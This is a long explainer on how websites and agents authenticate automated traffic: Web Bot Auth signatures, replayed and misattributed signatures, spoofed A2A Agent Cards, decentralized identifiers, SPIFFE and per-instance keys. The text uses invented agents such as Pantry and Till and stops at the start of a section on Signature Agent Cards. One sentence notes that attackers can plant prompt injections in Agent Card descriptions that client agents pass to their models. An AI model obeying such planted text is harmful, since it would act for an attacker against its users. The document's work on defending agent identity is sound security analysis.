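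Economists and biologists call this costly signalling. However, *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that the cost of a signal to honest animals doesn't determine whether honesty is stable. Honest signals can be free or even benefit the sender. Stability depends on the trade-off a sender would face if it exaggerated.

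Digital signatures are an extreme example of this property. Larkfield can sign a request with very little computing, but an impostor would have to steal Larkfield's private key. If only one of the 200 attackers stole the key, the exemption would let in about one more attack and still avoid 50 false alarms. It would be worthwhile unless a missed attack did more harm than about 55 false alarms.

A signature that only Larkfield can produce also gives it a reputation to protect, because the shop can hold it accountable for its past conduct. Without one, anyone can use the name, so impostors can exploit the trust Larkfield earns through good conduct, and Larkfield can plausibly blame them for its own misconduct.

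*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A signature makes the use of Larkfield's key verifiable in this sense. Larkfield can still withhold this fact by sending unsigned requests, and it can still sign a false statement about Pantry's purpose.

### Unverified names on routine traffic

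One argument for accepting unverified names is that most traffic under well-known names is genuine. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, suspected forgeries made up only 0.4% of visits under Googlebot's name. If those were all hostile and the site used the shop's behaviour check, exempting Googlebot would be worthwhile as long as a missed attack did less than about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. For Baiduspider, where the share was 2.5%, the limit would be about twice as much harm.

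But the university that the data came from already used lists of known IP addresses to filter out suspected impostors, and the researchers think this may explain the low rate. The figures therefore cover only the traffic that remained after a form of verification. The rate of forgery also depends on what an attacker would gain if the false name is believed. At the marketplace attacked in October 2026, the impostors went only to the sign-in page, so a low rate across a whole site would be a poor guide to the risk at that page.

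An unverified name is still useful when the sender gains little by lying. For example, some websites build their pages with scripts that crawlers don't run, so they send a ready-made version to visitors that give a crawler's name. This helps both the site's owner and the crawler's operator, while an impostor gets only another version of a public page. Unverified names are also useful for rough traffic statistics if nobody gains by distorting them.

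Unverified names also work when an honest agent decides for itself whether a rule applies to it. The robots.txt researchers posted a file that closed their test site to most bots. Bots calling themselves ClaudeBot, GPTBot and Amazonbot then requested almost nothing but that file. The site didn't have to verify them, because they read the rule and obeyed it. Impostors could ignore the file, but they could have done so without claiming a name.

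An unverified identity is also more believable when claiming it leads to worse treatment. If a site charges AI agents for pages that people read free, a visitor that says it is an AI agent is probably telling the truth. The site can safely charge that visitor, but it should be slower to block the company the visitor names, because a rival might accept the worse treatment to get that company blocked.

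## How can a website check which service sent a request?

Most websites still recognise automated visitors without using signatures. They read the name in the request, check the address it came from, or ask for a secret agreed with the visitor beforehand. These methods have weaknesses, but each is still useful, and sites can't drop them while most agents don't sign their requests.

### Names, addresses and shared secrets

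The user-agent string is the easiest of these for a site to read and for an attacker to fake. DataDome counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's crawler, Meta-externalagent, in early 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *DataDome report finds most organizations flying blind as agentic traffic surges* (2026). The string also identifies the visitor's browser. Meunier and Major (2026) note in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent may have to present itself as the Chromium browser for pages to display properly, even if its operator wants the site to distinguish its traffic. Honest crawlers still use the string to find the rules that apply to them in robots.txt, although Nottingham (2026) writes in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that a site may block a crawler's name because of impostors.

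An IP address is harder to fake because the site sends its reply there, so an attacker who gives a false address never receives the reply and can't complete the connection. Operators can therefore publish lists of their addresses for sites to check. This works well if nobody else uses those addresses, but many agents run on rented cloud servers. An address in Amazon's cloud may show only that the sender is one of Amazon's customers, and another customer may have it next month. An operator could buy its own block of addresses, but Meunier and Major describe this as expensive and slow, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner. Nottingham adds that an operator who changes addresses loses its reputation, and that a site that blocks an address also blocks everyone else who uses it.

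Reverse DNS lets a site check an address without keeping a list of known addresses. DNS normally turns a name into an address, and a reverse lookup turns an address into a name. Suppose a sender claims to be Googlebot. The site looks up the name registered for the sender's address and finds one that ends in a Google domain. Whoever controls an address can register any name for it, so the site also looks up the address for that name, which only Google can set. If the result is the sender's address, the site accepts the claim. But an operator that rents its servers may be unable to register names for their addresses. Minutes from a July 2025 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, also mention operational problems with reverse DNS.

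A shared secret works like a password that the operator and the site agree on in advance. Nottingham reports that some sites already recognise the monitoring services they hire by a header, which is a labelled line sent with each request. The method doesn't suit an agent that may visit any site. If the agent used the same secret everywhere, any site it visited could copy the secret and impersonate the agent elsewhere. If it used a different secret for each site, it would need an arrangement with every one of them.

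Some schemes use the secret to compute a code for each message instead of sending the secret itself. The site needs the secret to check the code, so it can also produce valid codes. The IETF warns that an attacker who breaks into such a site can impersonate the sender. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the site holds only the public key.

### What a signed request contains

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets crawlers and agents sign their web requests. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing web messages that the IETF published in February 2024. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote the current draft. An IETF working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, and it may still change.

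An agent that follows the draft adds three headers to its request. Signature-Agent gives the web address where the operator publishes its public keys. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, along with details such as when the signature expires. Signature contains the signature itself. The draft's sample request, for a page at origin.example.com, looks like this.

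| Part of the sample | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | signer.example.com | Where to find the public keys |
| Covered components | @authority, signature-agent | The signature covers the name of the site and the Signature-Agent header |
| created | 1700000000 | Signed on 14 November 2023 at 22:13:20 UTC |
| expires | 1700011111 | Valid until 01:18:31 UTC the next day |
| keyid | ba3e64== | A hash of the public key, shortened for the example |
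| tag | web-bot-auth | The protocol that the signature belongs to |
| Signature | abc== | A stand-in for a real signature |

To make the signature, the agent writes out the covered components and their values in a fixed format, then adds the list of components, the two times, the key's hash and the tag. It signs this text, called the signature base, with its private key. Nobody can extend the expiry time without the key, because the time is part of the signed text. The signed text does not include the page's path or the request's method, which indicates whether the request fetches a page or submits data.

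### How the site checks it

The site can check the signature itself or have a company that handles its traffic do it. Akamai, for example, checks signatures on its own servers and lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agents that pass. The check has four steps.

1. The site reads the three headers and confirms that the signature hasn't expired.
2. It fetches the key directory, a file listing the operator's public keys, from a fixed location at signer.example.com. It can skip this step if it has a recent copy.
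3. It finds the key in the directory whose hash matches the keyid.
4. It rebuilds the signature base from the request that arrived, and verifies the signature with that key.

The site fetches the directory over HTTPS, so the ordinary web certificate shows that it came from signer.example.com. The site can therefore find the right public key, as long as it knows which domain belongs to the operator.

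The fetch is risky because a stranger chooses the address. An attacker could direct the site to one of its own internal systems or to an enormous file. Meunier and Major recommend refusing internal addresses and limiting the size of the file and the time spent fetching it.

A site can also respond to a request before checking who sent it. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests this when speed matters, with any penalty applied to the sender's future requests. That is reasonable for a public page, but an online shop would find out too late that it had accepted a forged order.

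A broken check can go unnoticed. If a developer turns verification off and forgets to turn it back on, correctly signed requests still succeed. The IETF therefore advises also testing that invalid signatures fail.

### What someone can do with a copied signature

The sample signature lasts 11,111 seconds, just over three hours. Suppose Pantry, the invented shopping agent, signs a request in the same way to view a page of saucepans, and an attacker finds a copy in the shop's logs. Before the signature expires, the attacker attaches the three headers to a new request that tries a stolen password at the shop's login page. The shop rebuilds the signature base and gets the same text as before, because the site's name and the details in the headers are unchanged. The signature passes, and the shop attributes the login attempt to Pantry's operator, Larkfield.

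The copy wouldn't work at another shop, because the site's name would be different. At this shop, it would work with any method, path or body until it expires. The draft permits this minimal coverage but recommends more. The table shows how changes to the sample limit what an attacker can do with a copy.

| Change to the sample | What a copy still allows |
|---|---|
| None | Any request to the same site for about three hours |
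| Cover the method and path | The same kind of request to the same page, with any query and body |
| Cover the method and the full address | The same, but only with the original query |
| Cover the method, the full address and a hash of the body | A repeat of the same request |
| Shorten the lifetime to one minute | Any request to the same site, but only for one minute |
| Add a nonce that the site checks | Nothing, once the site has recorded the original |

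Protecting the body matters most when an agent submits data. If Pantry signs in to the shop and its signature covers only the site, method and path, an attacker who copies the request could reuse the signature while trying other usernames and passwords in the body. To prevent this, Pantry can put a hash of the body in a header called Content-Digest and sign that header. The shop must then hash the body it received and compare the result with the header, because the signature doesn't cover the body directly. The draft leaves this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages.

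Signing more of a request can also make legitimate requests fail. Some intermediaries reorder the query, the part of a web address that carries details such as search terms, and this invalidates a signature over the full address.

A nonce is a value that the signer uses only once. The site records each nonce and rejects any signature that repeats one. The site can also choose the nonce itself and ask the agent to sign again, as with the random number that guards against copied agent IDs.

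The draft doesn't require nonces, and a nonce has no effect unless the site checks it. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation, updated in August 2026, recommends sending a nonce but says Cloudflare doesn't validate it. Cloudflare relies on short signature lifetimes instead and says a minute is often enough, while the draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours. If the lifetime is too short, legitimate requests may fail because they arrive late or the two computers' clocks disagree.

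OpenAI's signatures have been more restrictive than the draft's sample. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* reproduces a request that OpenAI's browsing agent signed in August 2025. The signature covered the site, method, path and Signature-Agent header, included a nonce and was valid for an hour. If a site didn't check nonces, an attacker who copied the request could have reused its signature during that hour to send a different query or body to the same page.

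Nonces don't stop every replay either. *Replay attacks on HTTP Signatures*, Hoyland and Patton's slides for a November 2025 IETF meeting, describes a site hosted by two cloud providers that keep separate records of nonces. A dishonest provider can forward a signed request to the other, which hasn't seen the nonce. If the site charged agents $0.02 per request, the dishonest provider could run up an agent's bill.

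One proposed remedy uses a secret value that both ends of an encrypted connection can derive. The agent includes this value in what it signs, so the signature fails on any other connection. But it would also fail when an agent connects through an honest proxy, because the proxy opens its own connection to the site.

### Why the identifier is a web address

After a successful check, the site knows the address of the key directory and a key that the directory lists. The draft uses the address as the identifier because operators' keys change over time. If the key were the identifier, Larkfield would look like a new operator to every site each time it replaced its key. The address is only a claim until the site has matched it to a key that verifies the request, and the draft forbids sites from basing any policy on it before then.

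A site that stores keys must look up each key by both its hash and the address it came from. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at badger.example and sends the shop a correctly signed request that gives that address. The shop fetches the directory and stores the key. The attacker then signs another request with the same key but puts Larkfield's address in the Signature-Agent header. If the shop looks up keys by hash alone, it finds the attacker's key, verifies the signature and attributes the request to Larkfield.

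Larkfield can't prevent this by replacing its keys, because the shop never fetches Larkfield's directory. The signature is mathematically valid, and the mistake is in the shop's software. If the shop had searched for the attacker's key under Larkfield's address, it would have found no match, fetched Larkfield's directory, failed to find the key there and refused to attribute the request to Larkfield.

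A website can also credit a service's requests to someone else. According to the IETF minutes, Hoyland warned the working group in November 2025 that anyone can publish anyone else's public key at their own address. Someone who copied Larkfield's public key couldn't sign with Larkfield's key, but a shop that remembered only one address for each key might credit Larkfield's requests to the copier, who would gain a good reputation from them. Looking up the address and key together prevents this too, because Larkfield's signature covers Larkfield's own address. Cloudflare also requires operators to sign the directory with each key they want it to accept, which someone who has only copied a public key can't do.

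The location of a key directory affects how well its address identifies who sent a request. The standard location is reserved for the domain's operator, so the keys there represent the whole domain. The draft also lets operators publish keys elsewhere on a site. If the site hosts pages for many people, such an address might belong to any of them.

### Replacing and withdrawing keys

To replace a key, Larkfield adds the new key to its directory before using it and leaves the old one there until it expires. Sites still recognise Larkfield because its address hasn't changed.

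A site may accept signatures made with a stolen key even after the operator removes that key from its directory. Fetching the directory for every request would be slow, so sites keep a copy for as long as the operator's server permits, which is a day in the draft's sample directory. If the shop fetches the directory at 11:59 and Larkfield removes a stolen key at noon, the shop may accept the thief's signatures until 11:59 the next day. The draft defines no form of revocation, so Larkfield cannot use the protocol to tell the shop sooner. Larkfield could tell sites to refresh their copies more often, but they would then depend more on its server being available.

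Meunier and Major say that signature lifetimes are the only faster remedy. Short lifetimes limit how long an attacker can use copied signatures, but a thief who has the private key can sign new requests with new expiry times. A key can also have an end date, which is 30 days after its start date in the draft's sample directory. However, according to its documentation, Cloudflare ignores such extra fields.

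A site should stop accepting a key if the directory loads and no longer lists it. If the directory doesn't load, the site must not delete its stored copy of the keys. Otherwise, Larkfield's keys would stop working at every site that tried to refresh them while its server was down.

If the directory is down, a site with no stored copy can't check the signature. The draft recommends recording this as "unverified", separately from "verified" and "invalid". The site can use its usual methods instead, such as address lists and behaviour checks. It shouldn't treat the request as trusted, but the failed fetch doesn't show that the sender did anything wrong.

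### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at the stated address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't prove that the signer sent the request the website received, as the copied signatures show. According to the draft, it also doesn't prove who operates the agent, that the agent is benign or that the request is authorized.

The signature identifies an address, and the site needs other evidence to connect that address to a company. An attacker could register larkfield-agents.example, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. A company may also sign for agents that other people run. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which provides browsers for customers' agents, signs their traffic with a key for the whole service, although it plans to add keys for individual customers.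 A site that receives such a request can verify that it came through Amazon's service but not which customer's agent sent it. Cloudflare is experimenting with an extra header that would let trusted intermediaries name the operator behind a request. Operators can also publish a card that describes their agent, but a site needs separate evidence to verify the card's claims.

A hostile agent can sign its requests as easily as an honest one can. In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) compares agent identity to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it. A site can block a hostile agent's address, but the operator can register another domain and start again. The draft is meant to help honest agents that want sites to recognise them, and it doesn't try to stop hostile operators from returning.

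The draft also leaves out permission from the user. In one of its examples, Alice's agent uses a browser run by another company. The agent and the browser company both sign the request, and the browser company's signature also covers the agent's. The site can see that the browser company forwarded a request with the agent's signature, but it can't tell whether Alice's agent authorized the company to act for it.

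Double signatures could still help with disputes such as the one between Cloudflare and Perplexity. If Perplexity and BrowserBase had both signed the requests that Perplexity sent through BrowserBase's browsers, Cloudflare could have told those requests apart from the ones sent by BrowserBase's other customers.

### Why a missing signature isn't evidence of bad intent

Meunier and Major say that a site's operator can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature. Most web requests are unsigned, including those from people's ordinary browsers, which some agents also use.

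A missing signature means little while few visitors sign. In the earlier shop example, the odds that a request is honest are 49 to 1 before the shop checks for a signature. If 1% of honest requests and no hostile ones are signed, the odds for an unsigned request are still 48.5 to 1. If 90% of honest requests were signed, those odds would fall to 4.9 to 1. A missing signature would then be a reason for more care, although 83% of unsigned requests would still be honest.

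A missing signature is more informative when the request names a particular service as its sender. If an operator says it signs all its requests, an unsigned request under its name is probably a forgery. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, so an unsigned request under its name could be genuine.

Some defenders are stricter than the draft. DataDome blocks automated requests from unauthenticated bots and agents by default and labels them "Bad Bot", according to its *Bot Authentication* documentation. An honest operator can authenticate through reverse DNS instead of signing its requests, but if it does neither, it gets the same label as an attacker.

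### Who signs and who checks

In the 2025 AI Agent Index, ChatGPT Agent was the only prominent agent that signed its requests. It is no longer the only one, but two of the largest operators sign only part of their traffic.

| Operator | What it signs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from ChatGPT agent and Operator | In production, with signed requests seen by August 2025 |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore | On by default |
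| Google | Some requests from Google-Agent | Experimental, documented on 4 May 2026 |
| Meta | Some requests from Muse and Meta-WebIndexer | Unannounced, since about 12 October 2026 |

Cloudflare began accepting signatures as proof of identity on 1 July 2025, according to its *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025). Akamai, DataDome and the web hosting company Vercel can also check them. However, Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* described the protocol in August 2026 as "still niche on the open web".

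The information about Meta comes from Jérôme Segura, a researcher at DataDome, who is quoted in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). Segura saw Meta sign a growing but relatively small number of requests, though he gave no percentage. He concluded that sites still need to check visitors' browsers for other signs of automation. This is particularly important for Muse, which has usually looked like an ordinary Chrome browser.

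The draft protocol is meant to work without prior arrangement between agents and sites, but Cloudflare requires operators to register their key directories before it treats their signed requests as verified. Cloudflare's software also follows older drafts. According to its August 2026 documentation, it rejects the Signature-Agent header format that the new draft requires. Google's agent sends the header in the new format, according to Google's documentation. If both pages are current, Google's signed requests would fail Cloudflare's check.

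Google advises sites to use signatures in addition to IP addresses, reverse DNS and user-agent strings. A signed Google-Agent request carries the identity agent.bot.goog. If the signature is missing, the site should check the sender's IP address against the ranges that Google has published for its user-triggered agents since March 2026.

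## How can agents check one another, and tell one running copy from another?

A website can check a signature to identify the service that sent a request, but when two agents do business, each has to check the other. Suppose the invented shop opens a sales agent called Till, which takes orders directly from other agents. Pantry must verify that it has reached the real Till before sending Ines's address, and Till must verify whose agent is ordering.

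The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that agents use to find one another, hand over tasks and return results. Google introduced it, and the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now maintains it. Adoption is still limited. In *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Rijo (2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

### The Agent Card

An agent that accepts tasks over A2A publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed location on its domain. Till's card would give its name, the company behind it, its skills, the login methods it accepts and the address where other agents should send tasks. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a directory of such cards, lists 421 providers, 258 of which follow version 1.0 of the standard.

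The card describes only the agent that receives the task. Pantry, the caller, has to identify itself with credentials it obtained separately. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires Till to authenticate every request but leaves the method to Till's operator. A2A also doesn't tell Till which person is behind a request. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that engineers at the data company Eon found this when they deployed the protocol.

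A card can carry one or more digital signatures. Version 1.0, which the project froze in March 2026, set out exactly how to make and check them, as Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*. Reordering a card's fields or changing its spacing would alter its hash even if the content stayed the same, so the shop puts the card into a standard form before signing it.

1. The shop removes any existing signatures from the card, along with optional fields that it never filled in.
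2. It sorts the remaining fields and strips out unnecessary spaces.
3. It writes a short header that names the signature algorithm and the key. The header can also give a web address where others can find the public key.
4. It signs the header and the card together with its private key and adds the result to the card.

Pantry repeats the first two steps on the card it received, then finds the public key and verifies the signature. Both sides must follow the rules exactly. For example, one library always wrote out certain empty fields, so it rejected genuine cards that the official Python library had signed.

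Whoever writes a card chooses the address in its header from which Pantry gets the key, so an attacker's card for "Till" could point to the attacker's own key. Pantry should accept the key only if the address belongs to the shop's domain or the key is already on its own list of trusted keys. Even then, Ghumare notes, a client must decide separately whether it wants to give work to the organisation behind the key. The signature also doesn't show that Till has the skills its card lists.

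### What an attacker can do with an unsigned card

A2A doesn't require signatures. Its specification allows operators to sign their cards and recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. If Pantry accepts unsigned cards, an attacker can delete a card's signature instead of forging one.

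An attacker who controls the card can choose where Pantry sends the order. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which a false card copies a trusted one and changes only the address where tasks are sent. Pantry would see Till's name, company and skills, then send Ines's details to the attacker. AG2 adds that someone tampering with a card could remove a login requirement or advertise capabilities that the real agent lacks. An attacker can also put prompt injections in the card's descriptions, which many client agents feed to their models.

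Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) list the same weakness in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*. In their example, a false hotel agent diverts a traveller's payment to a phishing site. They blame the lack of mandatory signing. Version 1.0, released four months later, still did not make signing mandatory.

Their evidence on A2A comes from earlier literature rather than their own tests. They cite success rates of up to 70% for spoofing during discovery, when agents find each other, but that figure isn't specific to A2A. They did test the Agent Communication Protocol, in which signatures are also optional, and found that messages were open to tampering when the configuration didn't enforce signatures. This supports the general worry about optional signing but doesn't establish how many A2A deployments are exposed.

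The danger also depends on how the card reaches Pantry. If Pantry fetches it over HTTPS from the shop's own domain, the connection already protects it, just as it protects a key directory. The signature matters more when Pantry gets the card from a catalogue or a stored copy, or when someone breaks into the shop's web server but can't reach the signing key. The signature covers only the card, and Louck and colleagues point out that A2A doesn't require agents to sign the messages they exchange afterwards.

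### From a name to a key

All of this depends on Pantry knowing which domain, and therefore which key, belongs to the shop. Agents can find the key for a name in three main ways.

| Kind of name | Who controls it | What stops a lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Whoever registered the domain | Others can't get a valid certificate for the exact name, but anyone can register a similar one |
| Entry in an agent registry | The registry's operator | The operator's checks on applicants, if it makes any |
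| Decentralized identifier (DID) | Whoever holds the private key | Others can't use the exact identifier, but anyone can create a new one and call it Till |

Domain names work well when Pantry already knows the right one, perhaps because Ines has shopped there before. But if Pantry has to search for "Till", it may find a similar domain that an attacker registered last week.

A registry could prevent this by checking who applies for each name. It would then have the same role as a certificate authority, and its names would be only as reliable as its checks. A2A has no standard registry. Its specification mentions "curated catalogs", and Ghumare says developers have to choose or build their own. One proposal is the Agent Name Service, which *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* uses to let agents find one another. If there are several registries, two companies could hold the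 same name in different ones, so Pantry would also need to know which registry to trust.

A decentralized identifier (DID) is one that an agent or its operator can create without asking a registrar. It leads to a DID document, which lists the agent's public keys and the addresses where others can reach the agent. Many systems keep these documents on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can quietly alter. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue that central registration suits agents poorly, because operators copy and retire them at machine speed on platforms that don't trust one another.

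Being easy to create makes DIDs useful to attackers too. Ramil and colleagues assume in their own threat model that an attacker can register valid DIDs at negligible cost. Pantry cannot tell from Till's DID alone that it belongs to the shop, so somebody has to connect the two. The shop could publish the DID on its website, but then Pantry is again relying on the domain name.

### A challenge between two agents

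*AgentDID* shows how two agents could use DIDs to authenticate each other without a central service. Each agent has two key pairs. The operator keeps the administrative key, which can change the DID document. The agent holds the operational key and uses it for daily signing. If someone steals the operational key, the operator can replace it without changing the agent's DID.

Suppose Till wants to check Pantry. The exchange goes as follows.

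1. Till sends Pantry a nonce.
2. Pantry combines the nonce with the credentials that Till needs and signs the result with its operational key.
3. Till looks up Pantry's DID document, takes the operational public key from it and verifies the signature. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
4. Till checks each credential. The issuer must be on Till's list of trusted issuers, the issuer's signature must verify, the credential must be about Pantry, and it must not have expired.

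The third step stops a bot that has only copied Pantry's credentials.

AgentDID then checks Pantry's current condition. Till can give Pantry a small task, such as summarising a text and computing its hash with a tool, to see whether Pantry is working and how quickly it replies. If the two have dealt with each other before, each also computes a hash of their whole conversation. Pantry signs its hash and sends it to Till, and a mismatch means that Pantry has lost or changed part of the history.

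The designers tested the system on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. They registered 100 identities one after another. Each registration took 15.37 seconds on average and would have cost $0.88 on the real network, at average prices from December 2024 to November 2025. They then ran the whole check with between 1 and 50 pairs of agents at once. It took about 13.5 seconds however many pairs took part, and throughput rose from 0.07 to 3.25 checks per second. Authentication and the small task each took about 6.5 seconds, and comparing histories took less than a second. The agents spent most of the authentication time waiting for the blockchain.

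These results show that the system can run 50 checks in parallel, far short of the millions of agents it is meant to serve. A wait of 13.5 seconds might be acceptable before a large order but not before every price enquiry. An attacker could register more than 1,100 identities for $1,000, at $0.88 each, so the fee would do little to deter them. The tests measured speed and cost. The paper's argument for security is a proof that assumes operators and issuers do their jobs correctly.

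A nonce alone doesn't stop a bot from impersonating Pantry by forwarding messages. The bot tells Till that it is Pantry, and Till sends it a nonce. The bot then contacts the real Pantry, pretends to be an agent that wants to check it, and passes on the same nonce. Pantry signs, the bot forwards the answer to Till, and every check passes. In AgentDID's description, Pantry's signed answer doesn't include the name of the agent it is answering. If it did, the answer would name the bot, and Till would reject it.

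### Identities for running processes

Inside a company, agents can rely on the company's own platform to identify them, but many don't have their own identity. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. Anyone who copies such a key can act as any agent that uses it, and the logs won't show which agent acted.

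SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone, replaces such passwords with short-lived identities. The SPIRE software issues them. Suppose Larkfield uses SPIRE for Pantry.

1. Larkfield's platform starts a new Pantry process, which contains no password or key.
2. The process asks the local SPIRE service for an identity.
3. The service examines the process instead of taking its word. It can check, for example, which program is running, on which machine and under which cloud account.
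4. If these properties match a rule that Larkfield has set, the service issues a short-lived certificate or token with the name in the rule.
5. The process presents this to other services and obtains a new one before it expires.

This removes the risk of leaving a private key in Pantry's container image, the package from which the platform starts each copy. A thief who ran a stolen image on another machine would get no identity, because the process wouldn't match Larkfield's rules. If someone stole a one-hour certificate ten minutes after it was issued, they could use it for at most 50 minutes.

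The check verifies the process, not what the agent will do. Otsuka and colleagues write that it "authenticates the container and not the content". A hijacked Pantry would keep renewing its certificate. According to Ramil and colleagues, SPIFFE also doesn't establish which model the process uses.

Because Till is outside Larkfield, it can use Pantry's certificate only if it has the public key of Larkfield's issuing service and trusts that service's rules. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) group works on identities for processes that span several systems. Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE and WIMSE the most mature option for authenticating agents. They also describe a draft submitted to the group that would cover an agent's whole life cycle, but its security sections were unfinished in April 2026.

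### Why a shared key can't identify an instance

In November 2026, the WIMSE group held a joint session in San Francisco with the IETF group responsible for OAuth, a widely used system for giving software limited access to an account. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants discussed the client identifier, the name software gives when it requests access through OAuth. Flanagan writes that the standards community has often been imprecise about whether this name refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it.

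Telling copies apart matters as soon as one misbehaves. Suppose Larkfield runs 10,000 instances of Pantry, all signing messages with the same private key. Instance 4471 works for Ines. An attacker has hijacked instance 8032, which now writes "pantry:4471" in the messages it signs and sends to Till. The signature is valid because both instances have the same key, so it proves that the sender holds Larkfield's key but not which instance sent the message.

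When Till notices the fraud, it can block either 4471 or the key. Blocking 4471 cuts off Ines, and the attacker can continue under another number. Blocking the key cuts off all 10,000 customers. A stolen copy of the key would cause the same problem, and Larkfield would have to replace the key in every instance to stop the thief. Till could report the fraud to Larkfield, but the signature wouldn't help Larkfield find the instance responsible either.

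Larkfield can improve on this without giving Till more keys to check. It could keep the shared key on a gateway, a server that all of Pantry's messages pass through. Each instance would prove its identity to the gateway with a SPIFFE certificate, and the gateway would write the correct instance number into each message before signing it. Instance 8032 could no longer pose as 4471. But Till would have to trust the gateway to assign numbers correctly, and an attacker who broke into the gateway could write any number.

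### What a key for each instance adds

If each instance has its own key pair and a credential from Larkfield that links the public key to its number, Till can check the number for itself with a nonce. Instance 8032 can send its own credential, but it can't use Ines's. Till can block 8032 without blocking the other 9,999. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, would bring a similar proof to A2A by adding a public key to the Agent Card and having the agent show that it holds the matching private key.

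The expense and workload depend on how Larkfield issues the credentials. Registering 10,000 instances through AgentDID would cost about $8,800, and Larkfield would have to pay that again whenever it replaced the whole fleet. A local service like SPIRE has no registration fee. But if certificates last an hour, it has to issue 240,000 a day, and if it fails for more than an hour, every instance is left without a valid certificate. Larkfield also needs a quick way to tell Till which credentials it has revoked.

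A new instance has no history, so Till can't judge it by past behaviour. The credential therefore has to name Larkfield as well as the instance. Till can then use Larkfield's record to decide whether to deal with a new instance, and the instance's number to block it if necessary.

Giving each instance its own key doesn't guarantee that only one copy exists, because someone can copy the key along with the instance. Otsuka and colleagues say that nobody can ensure an instance is unique without binding it to hardware, for example by keeping the key in a chip that never releases it. A copy on another machine would then be unable to sign with that key.

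AgentDID's comparison of histories might also expose a copy, although its designers meant it to catch lost memory. Suppose a thief copies 4471 on Monday, and the real 4471 places an order with Till on Tuesday. If the copy contacts Till on Wednesday, it won't know about the order, so its hash won't match Till's. The method fails if the thief can read 4471's new messages, or if the copy approaches a shop that 4471 has never used.

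### Subagents and sessions

Agents can also create other agents. Suppose 4471 starts a subagent to compare saucepan prices, and the subagent contacts Till. Flanagan uses a similar case to ask what information the contacted service needs. If the subagent borrows 4471's key, Till can't tell the two apart. If it has only its own key, Till has no reason to connect it with Larkfield.

A parent link solves this if the parent signs it. Instance 4471 puts the subagent's public key in a credential and signs the credential with its own private key. Till checks the subagent's answer to a nonce, then 4471's signature on the subagent's credential, then Larkfield's signature on 4471's. Without 4471's signature, any bot could claim to come from 4471, and an investigator who followed the link would wrongly arrive at Ines.

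Each generation of subagents adds a signature for Till to check and a credential that someone may have to revoke. Revoking 4471's credential should also invalidate those of its subagents, but this works only if Till checks the whole chain each time. A hijacked parent can create subagents with valid links. A link shows where a subagent came from but not what it is permitted to do, and Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying permissions that pass through several agents.

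All these checks happen at one moment, but a task may last for hours, so Till has to make sure later messages come from the agent it checked. It can ask Pantry to sign every message, or tie Pantry's proof to the encrypted connection, as in the remedy proposed against replayed web requests. Signing every message takes more work, but it works through a proxy, which a proof tied to the connection does not. Pantry also has to repeat that proof whenever the connection drops.

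A2A tasks raise the same question when an agent stops halfway to ask for more authority. For example, Till might need Ines's approval for a more expensive saucepan, and the request might pass through several agents on its way to her. Ghumare warns that if her approval comes back as a reusable credential along the same route, every agent on the way can read it. The A2A specification therefore recommends sending such credentials directly to the agent that asked or, if they have to pass through others, binding them to that agent so that nobody else can use them. A credential that Till obtained for one step doesn't automatically cover the next.

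Not every service needs to identify an instance. Flanagan argues that the parties to a transaction need different information, and that using the same identifier for an agent across services could reveal a great deal about the agent's user. Till can quote a price to any agent, but it needs proof that it is dealing with 4471 when the agent wants to spend Ines's money or see her past orders.

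## Who can vouch for what an agent says about itself?

Till can check 4471's key to confirm which instance is placing the order. The rest of Pantry's ID consists of statements about the agent. How much Till should rely on each one depends on who made it and how they could know it was true.

Pantry can make a statement itself, for example by writing in a message that it buys household goods. Anyone who hijacks Pantry can change what it writes. If Larkfield signs the statement, a hijacked instance can't alter it and Larkfield can't plausibly deny having made it, but Till is still taking Larkfield's word. An outside party, such as the auditor Northgate, can also check the statement and then sign it. This gives Till a reason to believe the statement even if it distrusts Larkfield, as long as Northgate actually checked it.

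### The Signature Agent Card

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file in which an operator describes its crawler or agent to websites. The table shows some entries from the paper's sample card and what a site could check on its own.

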